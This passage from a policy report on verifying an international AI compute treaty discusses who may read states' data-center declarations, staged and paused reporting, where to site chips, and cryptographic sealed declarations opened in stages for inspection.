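Chips might eventually confirm their own rough location. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which servers in known places exchange messages with a chip and time its replies. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies by fiber within two milliseconds, round trip, is at most 200 kilometers from the server. This would show that the chip was still in the declared region without identifying the building. But the chip would have to prove its identity with a secret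 key, and an owner who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Existing chips probably protect their keys too poorly for this, so for now someone has to check in person.

### Who may read it

A state could send its declaration to its treaty partner alone, to an international agency, to all members of the treaty or to the public. The two best-known inspection agencies have different rules about this.

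The IAEA may not share what it learns from safeguards with other governments, with limited exceptions. Its board and the staff who need the information for their work may receive it. The agency can publish summaries if the board approves and the countries concerned agree. A state can reject individual inspectors and ask the agency to examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its 193 members have given up chemical weapons. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, it routinely gives each member's declarations to all the others, so that they can judge for themselves whether that member is complying.

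The OPCW does restrict what happens to the information afterward. It classifies confidential material as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected" (OPCW 2008), according to how much harm disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone. Inspectors may leave photographs and plans locked up at the site they inspect. Staff must store data in a form that does not directly identify the facility, as far as verification allows. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about its sites. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and they must still not disclose what they learned after that. If a member reports a breach, the director-general must investigate and in serious cases can lift the immunity that protects staff from prosecution, but the OPCW itself accepts no liability.

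Confidentiality rules protect a state against people who are not supposed to read its declaration, such as terrorists, saboteurs and governments outside the treaty, but not against governments that receive it lawfully. If the United States worries that China might bomb its data centers, and China receives its declaration, the United States can protect itself only by withholding, rounding or delaying facts. The OPCW's rules offer little protection against fellow members. The IAEA's offer more, because states declare to the agency rather than directly to other governments.

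Under the MIRI proposal, the agency would pass every declaration, report and inspection result, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Neither government trusts the other enough to rely on an agency's conclusions, so each would want to check the evidence itself. This is a sensible answer to cheating, but it gives the two most capable attackers the complete list of declared sites.

Adding readers also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each government that holds the list has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With two governments, the chance of a leak is about 2% a year. With 193, it is

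1 − 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 86%

The 1% figure is invented, and some governments guard secrets much better than others. Still, a worldwide register open to all members would probably not stay secret for long, so a state should leave out anything that would be unsafe to publish.

### When secrecy has failed

In May 2009 the US Government Printing Office mistakenly posted a 266-page document about American civilian nuclear sites on its website. It was a draft of the declaration that the United States was preparing for the IAEA. Some pages were marked "highly confidential safeguards sensitive", according to MPR News' *US accidentally releases secret list of nuclear sites* (2009). In GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found no damage to national security and no need for new protection at the sites. In FAS's *GAO*, the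 Federation of American Scientists finds it odd that the auditors still called the document sensitive and asked for stricter procedures.

The 2009 leak is reassuring about civilian sites in a powerful country, but it is little evidence about the risk to a small military data center whose address appears nowhere else. The leak came from the declaring government, so stricter rules at the IAEA would not have prevented it.

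The confidential IAEA documents that Iran obtained included questions that inspectors planned to ask in coming inspections, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Iran could have used them to prepare its answers, so a leak can help a state that is cheating as well as an attacker. Reuters also saw the confidential report in which the agency described the matter to its members, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*.

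A government might do better to publish the addresses of the largest data centers itself. Rivals already know them, nobody could later accuse the agency of leaking them, and journalists and local residents could point out large sites missing from the list. The agency could then concentrate on protecting a shorter list of small sites.

### Largest sites first

The treaty drafters' commentary at If Anyone Builds It, on their treaty to ban superintelligence, suggests that states could declare their data centers in stages. For example, they might declare and centralize sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. The drafters suggest this because intelligence services need time to get better at finding small sites. Stages also suit a state that fears attack, since the first list would tell a capable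 rival almost nothing new, and the state could see how the rival behaved before declaring its smaller sites.

The drafters warn that stages would give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. The early weeks matter especially because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, inspectors who track every new chip from the factory need to search for hidden ones only when a state joins. A chip hidden during those weeks may stay hidden for years. One remedy would be to forbid all chip movements from the first day and have each state immediately declare its national total for each type of chip. Inspectors could then compare the totals with sales records and the sites declared later. A state could still give a false total, but it would have to do so before it knew which sites inspectors would find.

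The order of the stages can also cause political problems. The MIRI proposal sketches a path in which the United States and China would exchange locations before they agreed on any limit on training. China has less compute, so it would have good reason to ask for both at once.

### Pausing reports in a crisis

START let a government suspend most reporting when it feared for its forces, and an AI treaty could include a similar clause. Under the MIRI proposal, an owner could already move chips in an emergency and notify the agency as soon as practicable. A broader clause could let the owner withhold the new location until the crisis ended.

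The danger is that a pause looks like the start of a secret dash for superintelligence. In the invented case used earlier, a rival that had seen successful inspections put the chance of an intolerable project at 10%, and it would attack if that chance rose above 25%. Suppose a government with such a project would pause its reports in a crisis 80% of the time, and an innocent one 20% of the time. Out of 100 governments, 8 of the 10 with a project would pause and so would 18 of the 90 innocent ones. After a pause, the rival would put the chance at

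8 / (8 + 18) ≈ 31%

and would attack. If innocent governments paused 60% of the time, 54 of them would do so, and the chance would be only 8 / 62, or about 13%. A pause is therefore safer if it is routine. The treaty could suspend reports automatically for both sides after an agreed event, such as an attack on any declared site, so that neither government had to choose a moment.

Some monitoring should continue while inspectors are away. Cameras and sensors could keep recording inside the data centers and store the recordings there until inspectors returned. The other side would have to wait to see them, but it would know that the owner could not easily erase them.

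### Where to put the chips

Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centers away from sensitive sites. A foreign inspector visiting a data center on an air base could learn a lot from walking past a new weapon, even though the AI chips themselves reveal little. The owner must therefore choose between refusing inspections and exposing the base. Putting the data center there also gives a wartime enemy another reason to bomb the chips.

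Some military computing will stay on bases. A state may withdraw nuclear material from IAEA safeguards for a military use that its treaties allow, such as fueling submarines, and tell the agency only the material's quantity and composition. Harack and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty could similarly exempt a small number of sites at first and tighten the rule later. They note that the size of the exemption would give some indication of how much computing power the military used.

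The size of the exemption that other governments could accept depends on what the treaty bans. The fictional state with 2.9 million H100-equivalents could exempt 5% of them, or 145,000. If 1,000 H100s need 12 days to finish a training run that the draft treaty would ban, 145,000 could in theory finish it in two hours. That could be acceptable under a treaty that covered only much larger projects. For a strict ban, a better option is the MIRI proposal to monitor sensitive sites mostly with automatic equipment and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

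The MIRI proposal also asks states to avoid keeping AI chips in the same buildings as unrelated computers, because mixing them makes it harder to verify what the AI chips are doing. It concedes that the burden of separating them may outweigh the benefit, since many data centers are mixed today. If the chips were kept separate, a rival that only wanted to stop an AI project could do so without destroying bank records, which might make it readier to attack. An enemy that wanted to disrupt the economy, however, would have less reason to hit a building that held only AI chips.

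The argument over remote sites is similar. Distance from cities would save lives in an attack but make the attack easier to justify. If a treaty required only the most dangerous projects to move to the desert, their location would reveal their purpose, however little the state declared. Requiring all new large sites to be remote would avoid this. It would also cost less than moving existing sites, and as long as computing power keeps growing quickly, the rule would cover most of that power within a few years.

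### One campus, two declarations

Merrow is a fictional campus in the suburb with the 330 similar buildings. It has 2,000 H100-equivalents in two halls. The 1,500 in the first hall train models, and the 500 in the second serve customers. A rival government knows roughly how many chips the country has but has never noticed Merrow.

A full declaration gives the rival everything in the second column of the table, while a reduced one gives the details to an international agency and only the contents of the last column to the rival.

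| Field | Full declaration | Reduced declaration | What inspectors can still check | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Street address | Area of 83 square kilometers; the agency's inspectors get the address when they visit | That the site exists and holds the chips | One of about 330 buildings |
| Chips | 2,000, with serial numbers | 1,000 to 10,000; serial numbers under a code | Every chip, during a visit | The size, within a factor of ten |
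| Connections | Full network plan | Plan stays at the site | Whether the second hall can join a training run | Nothing |
| Use | Current work in each hall | Last quarter's work for the whole site | Past work, from logs and meters | What Merrow did months ago |
| Power supply | Grid connection and generators | Nothing | Electricity use, from meters at the site | Nothing |
| Layout | Floor plans | Plans stay at the site | That no room is missing | Nothing |
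| Chip movements | 14 days' notice | Report afterward | Where the chips went, but not the journey | That the site grew or shrank, if it changed size class |

The reduced version limits inspectors most in checking current use. In about eight days, Merrow's first hall could finish a run that the draft treaty would ban, so under a quarterly report the owner could complete several before anyone checked. A strict ban would need equipment inside the hall that alerted the agency to a violation at once. The agency could then tell the rival about the violation without saying where it happened, at least until the owner refused to stop.

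The rival also can no longer check for itself. If its satellites found Merrow, it would have to ask the agency whether the site was on the list. With 20 questions a year and no other clues, it would have about a 6% chance each year of asking about Merrow. It would also have to trust the agency's answers, which governments that insist on seeing all the evidence themselves would probably refuse to do. Harack and colleagues suggest that third parties could carry out inspections at first, with the rival's own inspectors gradually taking over. But once those inspectors had visited Merrow, their government would know the address.

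If Merrow had 200,000 H100-equivalents, the rival would already know the address and probably the power supply. Rounding the location would protect nothing, and declaring only a size class would let the owner move tens of thousands of chips unnoticed. The owner of a site that large gives up little by declaring the exact address and count. It could still keep some information from an attacker by delaying reports of the site's use and keeping the floor plans on site.

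## Sealed declarations opened in stages

A government can also give a rival its complete list of sites in a form the rival cannot yet read, then reveal the entries one by one as long as the agreement holds. Cryptography lets the government fix the list's contents on the first day without revealing them. Lawyers and scientists sought a similar method around 1960, before the mathematics existed.

### Inspecting a country one region at a time

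Disarmament talks at that time kept stalling over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. According to the *Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals*, a Canadian government catalog (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982), some governments objected that checking every declared weapon before anybody had disarmed would be legalized espionage and might lead to an attack. Others refused to give up weapons until somebody had checked how many the other side had.

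Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, proposed dividing each country into regions. Each government would first tell an international organization only how many weapons it had in total and in each region. Inspectors would watch the borders between regions and the main rail, road and air hubs so that nobody could move weapons between regions. The organization or the other governments would then pick a region without warning. The government would hand over a detailed list for that region only, and inspectors would check it against the earlier totals and watch the government destroy the weapons there. The next round would open another region.

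Sohn presented a version of this plan in Moscow in late 1960, with the other side choosing a region about every six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn, Edsall Call Soviets Sincere In Recent Disarmament Proposals* (1960). A government that had crowded its weapons into one region might lose them all at once if that region was chosen, so it had reason to spread them evenly. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) mentioned zones as one possible way to extend inspections. The talks on general disarmament never produced a treaty, and Crawford and colleagues suspected that the method was too complex for governments to adopt with enthusiasm.

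Sohn's scheme committed a government to regional totals before it knew which region inspectors would see. But the government wrote the detailed list only after the region was chosen, so it could still adjust the details to fit the totals. A sealed list commits it to the details before the choice as well.

### How to seal a list

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good method, nobody can work out the document from its hash or find a second document with the same hash. A government can therefore publish a document's hash today and reveal the document years later, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text has not changed.

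Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, use hashes to seal a whole declaration:

1. The state writes an entry for each site and adds a long random number, which it keeps secret.
2. It calculates the hash of each entry.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results, until a single hash is left.
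4. It publishes that last hash, which can be as short as 64 characters.
5. To open an entry, it reveals the text, the random number and the few other hashes that a reader needs to recalculate the published one.
6. Inspectors visit the site and compare it with the entry.

With four sites, the state could open the fourth by revealing its entry, the hash of the third, and the joint hash of the first and second. The reader recalculates the final hash and compares it with the published one. If the state had altered the entry, the two would not match. The reader learns nothing about the other three sites. The method also works for long lists, since opening one entry out of 16 million takes only 24 extra hashes.

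An entry can contain further sealed parts. In Philippe and colleagues' example, a state first reveals the location of a weapons store but keeps the number of warheads and the amounts of uranium and plutonium sealed until just before an inspection. The other side supplies a random number for each entry, which proves that the state sealed the entry after receiving that number.

Older hash methods have failed. Researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, once a standard method, and a state that could do this could swap one entry for another. Philippe and colleagues knew of no one who had recovered a document from a hash made with the currently recommended methods. They suggest combining two methods, so that the seal holds as long as either does. Each government could also choose one that it trusts.

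### Why each entry needs a random number

Without the random number, a rival could work out an entry's contents by guessing. A country of 9.4 million square kilometers, roughly the size of the United States or China, has about ten million one-kilometer squares. If an entry contained only the number of a square, a rival could hash every number and look for a match. An ordinary computer can calculate several million hashes a second, so this would take a few seconds. If the entry also gave a chip count with a thousand possible values, there would be ten billion combinations, and the search would take about half an hour.

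Publishing only the final hash gives some protection, but opening an entry also reveals the hash of a neighboring one, which the rival can use to test guesses about that neighbor's contents. Adding a random 256-bit number to each entry before hashing prevents this, because the number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for any computer to try.

### Checking entries at random

Inspections of the opened entries test whether the list is correct. Suppose a state has sealed entries for 40 sites and 4 of them are false, perhaps because the buildings hold far fewer chips than the entries state and the rest are somewhere else. Inspectors open 10 entries at random. They miss the fraud only if all 4 false entries are among the 30 that stay sealed, and the chance of that is

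(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

They therefore have about a 70% chance of finding at least one false entry, while 30 locations stay secret. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| False entries among 40 | 5 opened | 10 opened | 20 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 69% | 92% | Over 99% |

Opening entries at random works well against a state that has falsified many of them, but is likely to miss a single false one. Philippe and colleagues note that random choices would give the inspecting side more confidence, but that the inspected state may prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. If the state chose all 10 entries itself, it would open only true ones, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the rest.

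### Sites missing from the list

Sampling cannot reveal a site that the state left out, so Philippe and colleagues make an entry for every place where a site could be. Their example is North Korea, which had refused to hand over a list the year before. They cover the country with a grid of 151,200 points, spaced one minute of latitude and longitude apart, and expect 100 to 200 of them to contain declarable items. The state seals an entry for every point, including the empty ones. Each entry has its own random number, so an outsider cannot tell an empty point from a missile base or count the bases.

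If the United States suspected a secret site, it would give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would open that one entry. If the entry showed that North Korea had declared the site, an inspection could wait until later in the process. If the entry was empty, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection and could no longer add the site to the list. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk gives a state good reason to make the list complete from the start.

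With a sealed declaration, the rival can check for itself whether a suspicious building is on the list. Under the reduced declaration for Merrow, the fictional campus, it had to trust an agency to say. But asking tells the owner which site the rival has found, and the owner may have time to empty the building. A treaty would also have to limit the number of questions, because unlimited questions would let the rival open the entire list. Most importantly, the rival has to find the site first, since a false "nothing here" stays sealed if nobody asks about that square.

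Philippe and colleagues suggest using the scheme during a freeze in which North Korea would stop producing weapons and promise not to move anything between sites. Satellites could watch for movements, and inspectors could tag the items they had counted. Each side could match its concessions to the other's, because disclosing one site would not reveal the others. This addresses the fear of handing over a target list but does less to reduce distrust. A government that doubts a list it can read is unlikely to believe a sealed one, at least until several inspections have gone well.

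### Proving a promise without a treaty

A state can use a sealed list even if no other government will sign an agreement. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report for UNIDIR by Patton and Podvig, proposes "demonstrative verification", in which a state publishes a promise and a procedure for proving that it is keeping the promise, then carries out the procedure alone. According to Crawford and colleagues, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin suggested in 1961 that each country should be responsible for demonstrating its own compliance.

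In Patton and Podvig's main example, a state has 300 missile silos and promises to put missiles in no more than 100. It publishes the locations of all 300, together with 200 hashes, each made from the name of an empty silo and a random number. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery or a University of Chile service that uses earthquake signals among other things, picks two of the hashes. The state reveals the name and random number behind each, partly to guard against listing the same silo twice, and shows that one of the two silos is empty. It could leave the silo's cover open long enough for commercial satellites to photograph it, since nobody would expose a missile to the weather for long, or film the opening live.

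If the state secretly deployed 150 missiles, 50 of the 200 supposedly empty silos would be full, and each demonstration would have a one-in-four chance of picking one of them. Over two years, with four demonstrations, the chance of picking at least one would be

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

The state would learn the choice a day in advance. Patton and Podvig think that is too little time to remove a missile, but they estimate that removing the warheads would take several hours and removing the missile several more, which might fit into a day. Shorter notice would be safer. The ten-digit random numbers in their worked example are too short for real use. With 300 silos there would be 3 trillion combinations, and a modern graphics card calculating billions of hashes a second could try them all in under an hour.

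The method suits silos because opening the cover shows whether there is a missile inside, but satellite pictures cannot show what a data center is computing. A government could use the method to show that it had left certain buildings idle, but it would hardly need a sealed list for that.

### Lists that change

Sites and their contents change, so the state has to keep replacing the list. Philippe and colleagues suggest that it sign and publish a new hash at regular intervals, computing each one from the current list and the previous hash. This forms a chain in which the state cannot alter an old list without invalidating every later hash.

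Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describes a more detailed version that gives each warhead a "passport" of linked, sealed entries. Whenever a government moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead, it adds an entry and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that one fact is true, such as that the warhead did not go to a forbidden place, without revealing anything else. The other side can check the proof without seeing the entry, and can occasionally ask the government to open selected entries. The system could handle several updates a day and combines an American and a Russian hash method. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed the State Department a prototype in 2023.

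The proofs show that the records obey the rules, but not that they are true. Perry expects them to be accurate because the United States and Russia each already track their warheads in a database, and an error could mean losing one. Keeping a second, fake database would also be risky, because foreign intelligence might notice that it did not match the country's actual activity. This argument is weaker for AI chips, because a company that loses track of a few hundred loses money but puts nobody in danger. There are also millions of chips, so a register might have to track whole racks or buildings rather than individual chips.

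### What sealing could do for data centers

Sealing a frontier data center's chip count and current work would be more useful than sealing its address, because rivals can see the building. Under a treaty that let owners report a site's use a few months late, an owner could wait to see what its rival had discovered and then write a report to match. If the owner had to seal its report at the time and open it later, it could still lie, but it would have to choose the lie before seeing what its rival had discovered. The rival would still learn of a forbidden training run only after the run had ended.

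Sealing the addresses is worthwhile for small sites. In the invented state with 380 data centers, a full declaration gave a capable rival 210 new addresses among the 300 small sites. If the state sealed those 300 entries and opened 30 at random, the rival would gain about 21 new addresses. The inspectors would have about a 96% chance of finding a false entry if a tenth of the 300 were false, but only about a 27% chance if three were. A 27% chance is too low for a strict ban, because a single small site could violate the draft treaty. It might be enough for a treaty that tried to prevent only much larger projects, which would need the chips of many small sites.

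Opening 30 new entries a year would also reveal all 300 addresses within ten years, unless the state moved its chips. Sohn's plan had less of this problem, because an inspected region no longer had the weapons an enemy would want to bomb. A data center usually keeps running after an inspection, so it remains worth attacking.

A sealed list would also make it harder for a state to hide chips while it declares its largest sites first and its smaller ones later. If the state had to publish a sealed list of everything on the first day, it could open the entries for small sites months later but not change them. In a crisis, it could keep publishing sealed updates instead of stopping its reports. Its rival could not read them, but would know that a record existed for inspectors to check afterward.

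In proposals for AI agreements, cryptography mainly protects what happens inside the data centers. Baker and colleagues want states to prove that their computing follows the rules without revealing their models, and add that the same techniques could protect declarations of who owns which chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require much more openness. Inspectors would continuously verify how all the chips at declared sites were used, and owners would have to switch off any chips that could not be verified well enough. Inspectors would need the addresses to do this, so under such a treaty the sealed list could only hide addresses from other governments or be used briefly at the start.

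A government can start sealing declarations before there is a treaty. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) recommended that states seal records of their arsenals long before agreeing to any inspections, so that they could later prove the history of each weapon. A government that sealed a list of its AI chips and their locations every few months from now on would reveal nothing at the time, and could later show inspectors where it had kept chips bought years before the treaty.
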